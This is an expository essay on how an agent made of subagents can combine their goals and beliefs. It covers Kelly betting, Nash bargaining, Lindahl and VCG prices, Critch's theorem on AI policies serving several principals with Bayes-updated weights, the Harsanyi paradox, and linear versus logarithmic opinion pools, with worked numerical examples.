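Brandl and colleagues observe that a Kelly bettor also maximises the Nash product for a shared action. The subagents correspond to possible states of the world, their weights to the probabilities of those states, and the actions to stocks. The Nash bargain is the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of its payoff. In the example, action a pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B, while c pays 0.7 in both. Splitting control between a and b is like backing both sides with a bookmaker who takes a large cut, and choosing c is like keeping the cash.

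The whole agent is a Kelly bettor here, but none of its subagents needs to be. The same was true in the bargain among possible selves, where A's single $20 stake was a public good for its heads-self and tails-self.

The subagents could also reach c without anyone solving the maximisation, by using a method from portfolio theory. In each round, every subagent divides its budget among the actions in proportion to the utility it got from each in the previous round, and the agent then divides its time in proportion to the total spending on each action. Suppose the agent starts by giving each action a third of its time. A gets a utility of 1/3 from a and 0.7/3 from c, so it puts 59% of its budget on a and 41% on c. B does the same with b and c. Each round multiplies the time spent on c, relative to a, by 1.4. After ten rounds c takes up 94% of the time, and after twenty it takes up 99.8%. Thomas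 Cover proved in 1984 that this process converges to the largest possible Nash product.

Under this procedure A never pays for b, and a subagent who puts in more currency never regrets it. But A pays for c, which isn't its favourite. Brandl and colleagues prove that a rule can't always be efficient if it spends each party's money only on that party's favourite.

### Why a subagent might misreport

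The personal prices depend on the subagents' utilities, so each subagent has a reason to make the compromise look less attractive than it is. Suppose B is honest, but A says that c is worth only 0.31 to it. The Nash bargain based on these reports chooses c with probability 0.72 and a otherwise. A's true utility rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and B's falls to 0.51. If A reports 0.29 instead, c looks worse than an even lottery between a and b, so the agent uses the lottery and A gets only 0.5. The agent also uses the lottery if both subagents report 0.31, so by lying they can lose everything they gained from bargaining.

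A trader's incentive to lie usually fades as a market for private goods grows, but with public goods it may not. Fain and colleagues describe a large group in which all but two people are indifferent between two projects, so the outcome depends only on what those two report, however many others there are. They design a randomised procedure under which a party gains almost nothing by lying, but it needs many more parties than options and finds the equilibrium only approximately. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland, which implies that every efficient procedure of this kind is open to misreporting unless one party dictates.

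One way around this is to charge the subagents in something they value for its own sake. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the action with the largest total utility and charges each party the loss that its presence causes the others. Without A, the agent would choose b and B would get 1 instead of 0.7, so A pays 0.3. B also pays 0.3. A can't reduce its payment by lying about c, because the amount depends only on B's utilities. *Public goods, social alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG relationship* shows that each party's VCG payment equals the smallest Lindahl price it could pay for the efficient choice.

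For subagents this solution has two drawbacks. Somebody has to take away the 0.6 that the mechanism collects, because if A got back part of what B paid, A could again gain by lying. VCG also maximises the sum of utilities, which may not agree with the Nash bargain. In this example both pick c at equal weights, but they differ once either subagent's weight passes 0.7.

Misreporting matters only if subagents can hide what they want. A person who models their own conflicting goals may know both sets of utilities, and could then calculate the Nash bargain directly. The personal prices would then be unnecessary, since calculating them requires the same information.

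### Tipping points

Suppose A's weight rises while B's falls. A weighted sum of utilities gives a a score of w_A and c a score of 0.7, so the agent does c until A's weight passes 0.7 and then switches to a completely. The weighted Nash bargain also stays at c until A's weight reaches 0.7, but from there it moves gradually. It gives c a share of

t(c) = (1 − w_A)/0.3,

and gives a the rest. At a weight of 6/7, which A would have after one head in the coin example, the agent does a for 11/21 of the time and c for 10/21. The table compares the subagents' utilities under different procedures.

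| Procedure | A and B at equal weights | A and B when A's weight is 6/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying control, no deals | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.14 |
| Weighted sum | 0.70, 0.70 | 1, 0 |
| Weighted Nash bargain | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.33 |
| Lindahl prices, shares of time | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.33 |
| Lindahl prices, one lottery | From 0.79, 0.50 to 0.50, 0.79 | From 0.94, 0.14 to 0.86, 0.33 |

Only Lindahl prices for shares of time always produce the Nash bargain. A market in lotteries allows that outcome but also allows others, and a market in control without deals doesn't produce it. VCG payments are compatible with the weighted sum but not with the Nash bargain at 6/7.

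When A's share of control is 6/7, the Nash bargain gives A exactly what it could have got by using that share on a, so the whole gain from cooperating goes to B. B gains because A is willing to contribute 1 toward a and 0.7 toward c. B therefore has to add only 0.3 to get c, and its small budget is enough to get c almost half the time.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* proposes a market that would divide this gain. The traders are moral theories, and each owns a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the person's confidence in that theory. A random number picks a point, and the owner of that point chooses the action. Before the draw, the theories can trade segments and sign contracts. If A and B each own half, they can agree to do c whatever the number is. If A owns 6/7, any contract they both accept must give A at least 0.86 and B at least 0.14.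 In a worked example, Lloyd chooses the contract midway between the best terms for each side. Here that would give A about 0.90 and B about 0.24, which differs from the Nash bargain in the table because A and B now bargain from 0.86 and 0.14 instead of from zero.

The gradual change also requires the agent to mix actions. If it must pick one action, maximizing the weighted Nash product leads it to choose c even when A's weight is 0.999, because a gives B nothing and makes the product zero. Choosing several indivisible things at once, such as the members of a committee, is even harder. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) uses a fractional Nash solution to show that, with up to eight voters, there is always a committee that no group of voters could improve on with its proportional share of the seats.

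### What does the currency measure?

Here subagents spend currency on influence over a shared action instead of on consumption, so its value depends on how it affects that action. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret a party's budget share as its probability of winning a prize that only one party can have. If a and b were the only actions, a share of 6/7 would give A its favourite with probability 6/7. When c is also available, the agent does c whenever A's share is between 0.3 and 0.7, so extra currency within that range is worth nothing to A in this decision.

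A subagent that cares only about its own utility therefore has no general reason to maximise the logarithm of its share. Suppose A and B bet on the coin, and the agent then uses their new shares as weights in a weighted sum to choose among a, b and c. If both bet as Kelly bettors, A's share after heads is 6/7 and the agent does a. After tails, B's share is 9/13, or about 0.69, just short of the 0.7 it needs for the agent to do b. By making the Kelly bet, B would lose its utility of 0.7 from c after heads and gain nothing after tails, so it should refuse the bet even though it thinks tails has a probability of 0.9.

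B would do better if it spent 0.47 on tails claims instead of 0.45 and put its other 0.03 on heads. Its share after tails would then pass 0.7, and the agent would do b. B's expected utility would be 0.9, compared with 0.7 if nobody bet. With weighted Nash bargaining, B would still get 1/3 after heads, but the Kelly bet would lower its expected utility from 0.70 to about 0.66.

These jumps smooth out if the same shares govern many decisions. Suppose the value of c varies between decisions, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the agent always uses the weighted sum. A subagent with a share w then gets an average utility of 2w − w². Each extra unit of influence is worth less than the one before, as with logarithmic utility, but losing all influence is no longer infinitely bad. If A and B bet on the coin to maximise the expected value of this utility, taking prices as given, the price of heads is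 0.20 instead of 0.35. A ends up with 90% of the currency after heads and 40% after tails, where Bayes' rule would give it 86% and 31%.

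## Does the bargain stay the same after evidence arrives?

An agent's subagents can bargain once, over a plan that covers everything the agent might learn, or they can bargain again each time it learns something. If they bargain over expected utilities, as in Nash's theory, the two approaches can lead to different choices even when the subagents agree about the facts.

Suppose A and B have equal bargaining weights and both know that a coin is fair. If it lands heads, they can divide a unit of money only one way, with 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B. If it lands tails, they can divide the unit however they like. If they fail to agree, both get nothing however the coin lands. When A's share on tails is x, A expects 0.45 + x/2 and B expects 0.55 − x/2. These always add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are 0.5, which makes x = 0.10. B therefore gets 0.90 on tails to make up for getting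 only 0.10 on heads.

If A and B bargain after the coin lands tails, they have no reason to consider heads, and the Nash bargain gives each of them 0.50. So if they agreed beforehand that A would get 0.10 on tails, A will want to renegotiate as soon as it sees tails. This again depends on the disagreement point. If A and B could keep their heads money without an agreement, they would bargain only over the tails money, and A would get 0.50 of it whether they bargained before or after the toss.

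The Kelly market avoids the problem because each pair of a subagent and a state is a separate party. A-if-tails and B-if-tails divide the tails money equally, whatever happens on heads, so A gets 0.50 both times. Once any state s has occurred, the part of the Kelly market's objective that still matters is

Σ_i w_i p_i(s) ln x_i(s),

which is a Nash bargain with weights updated by Bayes' rule. The same separation between states makes prices consistent over time under log utility. But a later bargain has to use the updated weights. If A and B gave heads 0.6 and 0.1, and then bargained after heads with their original equal weights, they would split the money equally and cancel the bet that A had just won.

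Bargaining state by state can, however, leave both A and B worse off than a deal made before the coin is tossed. Suppose they can divide the unit freely whichever way the fair coin lands, but money is worth 10 per unit to A and 1 to B on heads, and the reverse on tails. Bargaining state by state, they split the unit equally each time, and each expects 2.75. If A took everything on heads and B took everything on tails, each would expect 5. The principle that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences has an *ex ante* version, which applies to preferences before the uncertainty resolves, and an *ex post* version, which applies to preferences afterwards (Mongin and Pivato 2018). State-by-state bargaining can violate the ex ante version.

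### Boston, Atlanta or California

Garrabrant defends bargaining in advance with a story about a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and she would like about as much as Boston. They plan to move there if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because the California plan already benefits him so much.

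The numbers below fit this story, with each spouse's gain measured from what they would have if they couldn't agree.

| | Wife's gain | Husband's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.4 | 18.5 |

The couple violate the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer Boston to Atlanta, you should also prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta. The chance of California is the same in both lotteries, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

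Critics argue that such preferences make people exploitable. A dealer could let the couple choose between the two plans, wait until the job falls through, and then charge a penny for switching from Atlanta to Boston. If the couple then prefer Boston, they pay for something they could have had for free.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the offer. They still care about how well the husband would have done in California, so they keep to the policy they chose before they knew about the job. Garrabrant also imagines that they accept the job without discussing a fallback, and then its funding disappears overnight. They should still move to Atlanta, because they would have chosen to if they had considered the question in advance.

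This reply protects the couple from the dealer, but the husband now gives up Boston in return for a chance that didn't work out, much as A's tails-self pays for a bet that only its heads-self can win. The example also depends on the couple being unable to compensate each other. If money could make up for the wrong city, a contract might leave both better off than moving to Atlanta would, which is why Garrabrant chose a decision as large as a permanent home. One could also keep the axiom by treating Atlanta after a lost job as a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job. The couple's utility would then depend on what might have happened as well as on where they live.

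In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) thinks a group should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and objects to the Nash solution because it violates them. If an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash solution is to toss a coin. But for a group that satisfies the axioms, the expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so the toss can't be better than both. And if the loser objects after the coin has landed but before anyone has received the item, the Nash solution is still to toss a coin.

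Peitler suggests that tossing a coin appeals to us for reasons that don't conflict with the axioms. The two people may value a public toss because it treats them equally. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these reasons applies to the couple, who toss no coin and whose choice isn't a tie, so Peitler would have to say that their change of plan is a mistake.

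### Rules that give the same answer before and after

A weighted sum of utilities doesn't have this problem, because expectations are additive. If the parties agree on the probabilities and the weights stay fixed, a plan maximises the expected sum exactly when it maximises the sum in every state that could occur. The couple's preference between Boston and Atlanta then can't depend on the job in California.

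Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that any rule satisfying Pareto optimality and a linearity condition must be essentially utilitarian. The linearity condition can be read as requiring the same choice before and after the uncertainty resolves. Nash bargaining over expected utilities fails this condition, and state-by-state bargaining can fail Pareto optimality.

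A weighted sum can leave ties, though. In the 90/10 example with equal weights, every division of the tails money gives the same total. With unequal weights, one subagent gets everything on tails. Breaking the tie by taking the midpoint of the tied outcomes would give A 0.50 both before and after the flip, but choosing the tied outcome that equalises expected money would give A 0.10 before and 0.50 after. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) work out which ways of breaking ties keep a utilitarian rule linear when there are two parties.

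Baris's *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* keeps most of Nash's axioms but replaces the disputed one, contraction independence, with a weak form of linearity. The result is the relative utilitarian solution, which measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained and maximises the sum of these fractions. Evidence can still change the weights under this rule, because it can change the most each party could gain. In the 90/10 example, before the evidence arrives, A could gain at most 0.95 in expectation and B only 0.55, so a unit of money counts for more in B's hands and B gets all of it on tails. After tails, each could gain a full unit, so every division gives the same sum.

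### Parties with different beliefs

The best-known argument for a weighted sum is a theorem by Harsanyi, which assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato note that the theorem extends poorly to Leonard Savage's theory, in which each person's probabilities come from their own preferences and so can differ from other people's.

Critch's theorem covers parties who disagree about the facts. In Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the parties might be two nations that share an AI system, or a couple who buy a household robot. They must choose a policy for it before it observes anything. Each party judges the policies by its own beliefs, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities for some starting weights μ_i. After the agent has made observations o, it chooses its next action to maximise

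Σ_i μ_i P_i(o) E_i[U_i | o].

Here P_i(o) is the probability that party i gave to those observations, taking the agent's own actions as given, and E_i[U_i | o] is the utility that party i would now expect. Dividing by the total of the coefficients gives the current weights:

μ_i′ = μ_i P_i(o) / Σ_j μ_j P_j(o).

This is Bayes' rule, although the weights determine whose goals the agent pursues as well as whose forecasts it trusts.

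The proof relies on the agent's ability to choose randomly between two policies at the start, which lets it achieve any weighted average of the expected utilities those policies give the parties. The achievable combinations therefore form a convex region. At any point on the region's outer edge, one can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the starting weights.

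The second step splits each party's expected utility by what the agent might observe, since E_i[U_i] = Σ_o P_i(o) E_i[U_i | o]. The weighted sum then becomes

Σ_o Σ_i μ_i P_i(o) E_i[U_i | o].

The agent's actions after one observation don't affect the terms for other observations, so the best policy maximises each term separately. Repeating the argument for later observations gives the updated weights at every stage. If the parties share all their beliefs, the P_i(o) are equal and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

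In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see red and Bob is 90% sure that it will see green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 27, while an equal split would give each only 20. With a fixed weight on Alice's utility, the robot would divide the cake the same way whatever colour it saw. It would give Bob everything if the weight was below 1/3, Alice everything if it was above 2/3, and each of them half if it was in between. If the robot instead starts with equal weights and updates them, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green, so she gets the whole cake on red and Bob gets it on green.

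State-by-state bargaining does worse here. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on red, the Nash bargain gives Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and splits it otherwise. With the weights reversed on green, each expects 24.9.

Critch describes the policy as settling a bet at every step. The simplest case in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) is a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects no other decision either bettor will make, but it matters to whoever holds the stakes.

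Critch also offers a stranger reading, in which the agent acts as if a hidden coin had decided both which party is right about the world and whose utility it should maximise. The weights are the agent's credences about how that coin landed. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but a person who acted this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question when they were only learning which of their outlooks predicted better.

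The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch doubts that people ever reach that point, because they usually stop arguing before checking that they mean the same thing by their words. Critch's paper notes that if Alice knows Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information.

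### Where the starting weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Maximising one party's utility and ignoring the other's is also Pareto-optimal, and Critch leaves disagreement points to future work. Nash bargaining can fill this gap. Let U_i be party i's expected gain over the disagreement point under a whole policy, judged by its own beliefs, and let w_i be its bargaining weight. The Nash bargain maximises Σ_i w_i ln U_i. If the solution gives the parties gains of U_i*, then a small move towards any other achievable combination can't raise this sum, so

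Σ_i (w_i/U_i*) (U_i − U_i*) ≤ 0.

The same policy therefore maximises Σ_i μ_i U_i, with μ_i proportional to w_i/U_i*. The μ_i are Critch's starting weights, and Bayes' rule determines how they change. No subagent needs logarithmic utility, because the logarithm is used only once, to choose the policy.

The couple's starting weights are proportional to 1/2.2 and 1/8.4, or about 0.79 for the wife and 0.21 for the husband. They agree about the odds of the job, so the weights stay the same when it falls through. Atlanta then scores 2.79 and Boston 2.42, so if they keep these weights, they won't want to change their plan. They go back to Boston only if they restart the bargaining.

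In the 90/10 example the starting weights are equal, so after tails the agent is indifferent between all divisions. It can't recover the 0.10 from its weights and has to remember the plan. The weights identify a flat side of the achievable region but not a point on it. Critch acknowledges this limitation and suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the boundary curves. If A and B each valued money at its square root, for instance, the bargain made beforehand would give A about 0.35 on tails. The weights would be about 0.42 and 0.58, and after tails only that division would maximise the weighted sum.

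The method also applies when A and B assign heads their usual probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, and share an action after the flip. The options are again a (A's favourite), b (B's favourite) and the compromise c, which is worth 0.7 to each.

| Policy | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| c whatever happens | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Equal starting weights: a after heads, c after tails | 0.88 | 0.63 |
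| Nash starting weights: a after heads, a mixture of b (40%) and c (60%) after tails | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The Nash starting weights are 27/55 for A and 28/55 for B. This small difference brings B's weight after tails to exactly 0.7, where b and c tie. B then does better than it would if the agent always chose c. Equal starting weights also give a Pareto-optimal policy, but B does worse under it.

### Are the updates bets that anyone would want to make?

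In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski considers agents who can somehow agree on a Pareto-optimal policy, and applies Critch's theorem to the coalition they form. Each member's weight in the coalition then changes the way a bettor's money does in a market of Kelly bettors, so the members are in effect Kelly betting their influence.

Demski finds it strange that the members' bets follow one simple formula. Demski thinks the main reason to make Kelly bets is that one's utility is logarithmic in what one is betting. But shared choices have tipping points, so a selfish member would be indifferent to some bets of its weight and care a great deal about others. Arguments about long-run growth don't explain the formula either, because the theorem also covers a coalition that makes a single decision.

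Demski concludes that the bets are altruistic. They make sense because they keep the coalition's policy Pareto-optimal, even if no member would choose them for itself. Demski had previously taken for granted that people would be happy to bet on their beliefs, and thinks that this assumption hides the difference between what makes sense for the group and for each member.

Demski doesn't conclude that altruists should make Kelly bets with money. People exchange money for other things, whereas coalition weights are more like prices or exchange rates, and a member doesn't spend its weight to get something done. This also fits the formula for the starting weights, since doubling the scale of A's utility halves A's starting weight relative to B's and leaves the policy the same.

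One commenter objected that selfishness is enough to explain the bets. In the cake example, as the value of half a cake rises, Alice and Bob both prefer the bet until that value reaches 27, which is also where the robot's weighted sum switches from the bet to the split. On this view, the weight that a losing party keeps reflects how bad a result it was willing to risk in a case it thought unlikely, and is not compensation for losing. A reply conceded that selfish parties would agree to a bet that is a Pareto improvement.

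Another commenter asked whether the bets could be justified directly, as trades that benefit both sides. With the actions a, b and c, they can. Suppose the agent would otherwise always choose c. If it does a after heads instead, A expects to gain 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and B expects to lose 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. In return, the agent does b 40% of the time after tails. A expects to lose 0.11 from this change, and B expects to gain 0.11. Both expect a net gain from the trade, which produces the Nash policy in the table.

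Demski and the critic can therefore both be right. B would refuse a Kelly bet that started from equal weights. It would accept the whole Nash policy for selfish reasons, but only before the flip. After heads, the agent does a and B gets nothing, so B would rather go back to c.

A third comment suggested that the argument might work equally well for fractional Kelly betting, since the first price would be the same if everybody staked the same fraction. Demski answered that the weights would then move too little, and later decisions would be wrong. Those decisions wouldn't always be wrong. If Alice and Bob both bet half the Kelly amount, Alice's weight after red would be 0.7 instead of 0.9, which is still above 2/3, so she would still get the whole cake. But only the full Bayesian update gives a Pareto-optimal policy for every set of actions the agent might face.

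Critch is less comfortable with the bets than Demski. In the interview with Filan, Critch says the theorem describes what Pareto-optimal policies do and isn't a recommendation. Critch's example is a guest who agrees to appear on a podcast because they wrongly trust the recording software with their privacy. The guest has in effect lost a bet, and a long-running agent makes bets like this at every step. If A and B start with equal weights and the coin lands heads six times in ten flips, A ends up with about 1,800 times B's weight. This is ordinary learning if B is a hypothesis, but if B is a party with its own goals, the agent has almost stopped serving B because B predicted the coin flips badly.

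Critch sees a trade-off here between cooperation and fairness, because B's mistaken confidence helped make the deal attractive to B. If the agreement protected B from its own errors, B would expect less from it beforehand and might not sign. Critch would like the parties to share information before they commit, so that fewer of them agree to policies they would reject if they knew more.

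## Can a group of subagents be treated as one subagent?

Every market and bargain so far has started from a fixed list of subagents, but an agent doesn't come with such a list. A desire to go out might be one subagent or two, one that wants to swim and one that wants to see a film. If betting and bargaining describe the same agent, its behaviour shouldn't depend on where we draw these boundaries.

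### Kelly bettors can merge

Let G be any group of Kelly bettors, with total wealth w_G = Σ_(i in G) w_i. Each member spends w_i p_i(s) on claims on state s, so the group spends

Σ_(i in G) w_i p_i(s) = w_G p_G(s), where p_G(s) = Σ_(i in G) w_i p_i(s)/w_G.

This is what a single Kelly bettor would spend if it had the group's money and the wealth-weighted average of the members' beliefs. An outsider who saw only the bets couldn't tell the two apart. After each flip, money moves between the members, so the single bettor has to revise its belief by Bayes' rule, as Marge did, to keep matching the group's bets.

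Bettors who stake everything on the likelier side fail this test, which is why Marge's bet stopped matching A and B's when all three maximised expected money. To see how much the boundaries can matter, suppose A, B and another subagent, D, each have $100 and bet at even money. D agrees with A that heads has a probability of 0.6.

| Who counts as one bettor | Net bet if each stakes everything | Net bet if each bets Kelly |
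|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | $100 on heads | $40 on tails |
| A and B merge | $100 on tails | $40 on tails |
| A and D merge | $100 on heads | $40 on tails |
| All three merge | $300 on tails | $40 on tails |

When A and B merge, B gains control of A's money and the whole agent switches sides. Garrabrant compares Kelly betting to proportional representation, and staking everything to majority rule, where it matters a lot who votes in which block.

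Risk aversion alone doesn't let us treat a group of bettors as one bettor with a fixed belief. Suppose A and B both have a relative risk aversion of 2. If a house charges 0.50 for a claim on heads, they jointly bet like one bettor with the same risk aversion who gives heads a probability of 0.31. If the house charges 0.20, that probability is 0.33, so the pair's joint belief depends on the price. Kelly bettors aren't the only ones whose joint belief is independent of prices. The same is true of traders with exponential utility, although their joint belief is the logarithmic pool of their individual beliefs instead of the average.

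The merged bettor also has to remain a price-taker, which is less plausible the larger the group is.

### Bargains between groups

Nash bargaining passes the test under stricter conditions. Suppose the subagents form two groups, G and H. Let x_i be subagent i's gain over its own disagreement point and v_i its weight within its group, where the weights in each group add up to one. A group that bargains internally ranks outcomes by the score

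S_G = Π_(i in G) x_i^(v_i).

If the groups then bargain with each other, with weights W_G and W_H, and both have a disagreement score of zero, they maximise

S_G^(W_G) × S_H^(W_H) = Π_(i in G) x_i^(W_G v_i) × Π_(i in H) x_i^(W_H v_i).

Treating a group of subagents as one subagent is equivalent to holding one large bargain among all the subagents, in which each subagent's weight is its weight within its group times the group's weight. If a group has 60% of the total weight and a member has half of the weight within the group, that member has 30% of the weight in the large bargain.

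A disagreement score of zero is a strong assumption, because a group can usually achieve something without the other group. Let D_G be the score that G would reach if its members cooperated only with each other, and define D_H in the same way. If the groups have equal weights, they now maximise

(S_G − D_G)(S_H − D_H) = S_G S_H − D_H S_G − D_G S_H + D_G D_H.

The last term is a constant and the first is the large bargain. The two cross terms can change the outcome, and both disappear only if D_G and D_H are zero. This requires each group to have at least one member who would gain nothing if the group acted alone. So if every member of both groups would gain if their group acted alone, the bargain between the groups generally differs from a bargain among everyone.

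Suppose four subagents that want to eat, sleep, work and play divide 100 hours. Each would get nothing on its own. Eat and sleep can secure 60 hours by acting together, but work and play can secure none. If all four bargain from zero, each gets 25 hours. If eat and sleep bargain as a group, D_G is 30 and D_H is 0. The product is then largest when eat and sleep get 40 hours each and work and play get 10 each.

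Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, propose a rule between these two. They subtract only what each individual could get alone, and treat what a coalition could get as a constraint on the outcome, so a group affects the division only when it has a credible reason to leave. In the example, eat and sleep must get at least 60 hours between them, so they get 30 each and the other two get 20 each. If eat and sleep could secure only 40 hours together, the constraint would have no effect, because an equal division already gives them 50.

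Unlike the parties in Nash's theory, a group that bargains internally may also prefer a lottery to any of its possible results. If eat and sleep toss a coin for one hour that they can't divide, each expects half an hour, so their joint score for the toss is 1/2. But either result gives one of them nothing, so its joint score is zero. Nested bargains therefore match one large bargain only if the group calculates its score from its members' expectations, instead of averaging its scores for the possible results.

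### Does joining a group cost influence?

The group's weight must also equal the sum of its members' weights. When Kelly bettors pool their money, the group's wealth is automatically the sum of theirs, but bargaining has no such rule. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) studies a version in which every group has the same weight and divides it equally among its members. If three parties bargain separately over one unit, each gets 1/3. If two of them form a group, they get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2.

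Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox, because people usually expect to gain bargaining strength by joining forces. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reports the explanation that parties who merge give up their separate rights to make proposals and share a single right. It then modifies a negotiation model so that a group's chance of making the final proposal is proportional to its size.

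*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) shows that a few axioms, including one about consistency, lead to a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least zero. Suppose three equal subagents are dividing one unit and two of them merge. With α = 0, every group counts equally and the two who merge lose. With α = 2, they would get 0.4 each, so everyone would want to be in a large group. Grouping leaves a simple division like this unchanged only if α = 1.

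Group boundaries still have some effect even if every member has a right to talk. Vidal-Puga considers three traders, two of whom can bargain as one unit against the third. Each of the two expects 1.135 if they bargain separately, 1.125 if they merge and share one right to talk, and 1.167 if they merge and keep both rights. Merging therefore helps them only if they keep both rights. In this model, a whole group may drop out of the negotiation if its proposal fails, so the boundaries still affect what the parties get when talks break down. As with the cross terms, adding up the members' weights isn't enough if the groups have fallbacks of their own.

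### Goals as probability distributions

In *The coalitional frame*, AI researcher Richard Ngo hopes to show that coalitions are the most natural kind of agent, and that an agent fixated on a single simple goal is what remains when a coalition breaks down. Ngo credits Garrabrant with persuasive arguments that a bargain needn't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If so, a theory that requires every agent to maximise an expected utility can't treat a coalition as an agent.

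In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo suggests replacing utility functions with models of how one wants the world to be. A goal would then be the same kind of thing as a belief, and we could ask how far apart the two are. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". For example, someone building a cathedral may know in detail how its parts should fit together but be unable to say which lottery over worse cathedrals they would prefer.

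The simplest version of this idea represents both beliefs and goals as probability distributions. A subagent that wants to stay home gives staying home a high probability, and the agent acts by drawing an outcome from the whole group's distribution. To treat a group as one subagent, we need a rule for merging its members' distributions. We can derive either of the two standard merging rules, called pools, from an expected logarithm, depending on whose expectation we take.

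Let q be the group's distribution. One way to choose it is to maximise

Σ_i w_i Σ_o p_i(o) ln q(o) = Σ_o [Σ_i w_i p_i(o)] ln q(o).

By Kelly's lemma, q(o) = Σ_i w_i p_i(o), which is the linear pool. Here each subagent uses its own probabilities to calculate the expected score of the group's forecast.

The alternative is to draw outcomes from q and let each subagent score them by the logarithm of its own probability. If that were all, the group would put everything on the outcome with the highest weighted score. To keep some variety we add the entropy of q, which is largest when q spreads its probability evenly, and maximise

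Σ_i w_i Σ_o q(o) ln p_i(o) − Σ_o q(o) ln q(o).

Write r(o) for the logarithmic pool, Π_i p_i(o)^(w_i)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is then

ln Z − Σ_o q(o) ln[q(o)/r(o)].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from r, which is never negative and is zero only when q = r. So the group chooses the logarithmic pool.

For A and B with equal weights, the first calculation gives heads a probability of 0.35 and the second gives it 0.29. The second figure also depends on how much we value entropy: heads would get 1/7 if entropy counted half as much, and 0 if it didn't count at all. Lee and colleagues derive both pools by minimising a weighted sum of divergences. Measuring each subagent's divergence from the group gives the linear pool, and measuring the group's divergence from each subagent gives the logarithmic one. Garrabrant's derivation of Bayes' rule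 differs from the usual one by the same reversal of direction.

The first calculation is appropriate if the p_i are beliefs, because the world produces the outcome and the group needs a forecast that its members expect to score well. The second is appropriate if the p_i are goals, because the group produces the outcome and its members judge what they get. Knowing only that the agent maximises an expected logarithm therefore isn't enough to determine which pool it should use.

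### Both pools ignore the boundaries

Merging some subagents first and then pooling the result with the others doesn't change the final linear or logarithmic pool, as long as the group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. In the linear pool, each member's weight within the group is multiplied by the group's weight. In the logarithmic pool, these weights multiply as exponents, and the group's normalising constant cancels when the final pool is normalised. Lee and colleagues prove this for logarithmic pools, including the special case they call cloning invariance, in which one subagent splits into identical copies that share its weight.

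But sharing the weight is essential. If B copied itself and all three subagents then had equal weights, the logarithmic pool's probability of heads would fall from 0.29 to 0.21. If an agent let its subagents multiply like this, each subagent would gain by splitting, which is the opposite of the Harsanyi paradox.

The group also has to use the same pooling rule among its members as it uses with outsiders. Suppose A, B and D have equal weights, and groups pool linearly inside but logarithmically with outsiders. Heads then gets a probability of 0.43 if A and B merge first, but 0.39 if A and D merge first. An agent whose subagents share beliefs by one rule and goals by the other may therefore need to know which are beliefs and which are goals before it can ignore the boundaries between subagents.

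A drawback of this invariance is that the group's members can't be identified from its distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, for any weights with at least two of them positive. For example, a pair that gives heads probabilities of 1/3 and 1/4 pools to the same 0.29 as A and B, even though this pair hardly disagrees.

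Ngo has a related doubt about defining a model of the world by the observations it predicts. Ngo compares this to defining a parliament by the laws it passes, when the interesting part is how its members compromise. Ngo also distrusts methods that minimise a single overall measure of inconsistency, and would prefer most disagreements to be resolved locally. Both derivations of the pools minimise such a measure, and they specify what a group should settle on but not how its members reach it.

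### Can every member gain?

A group might also need to benefit its members, or they would have no reason to form it. Lee and colleagues take a subagent's utility for an outcome to be ln p_i(o), partly because neural networks are usually trained to maximise log-probability. Subagent i's gain from joining a group with distribution q is

Δ_i = Σ_o q(o) ln p_i(o) − Σ_o p_i(o) ln p_i(o).

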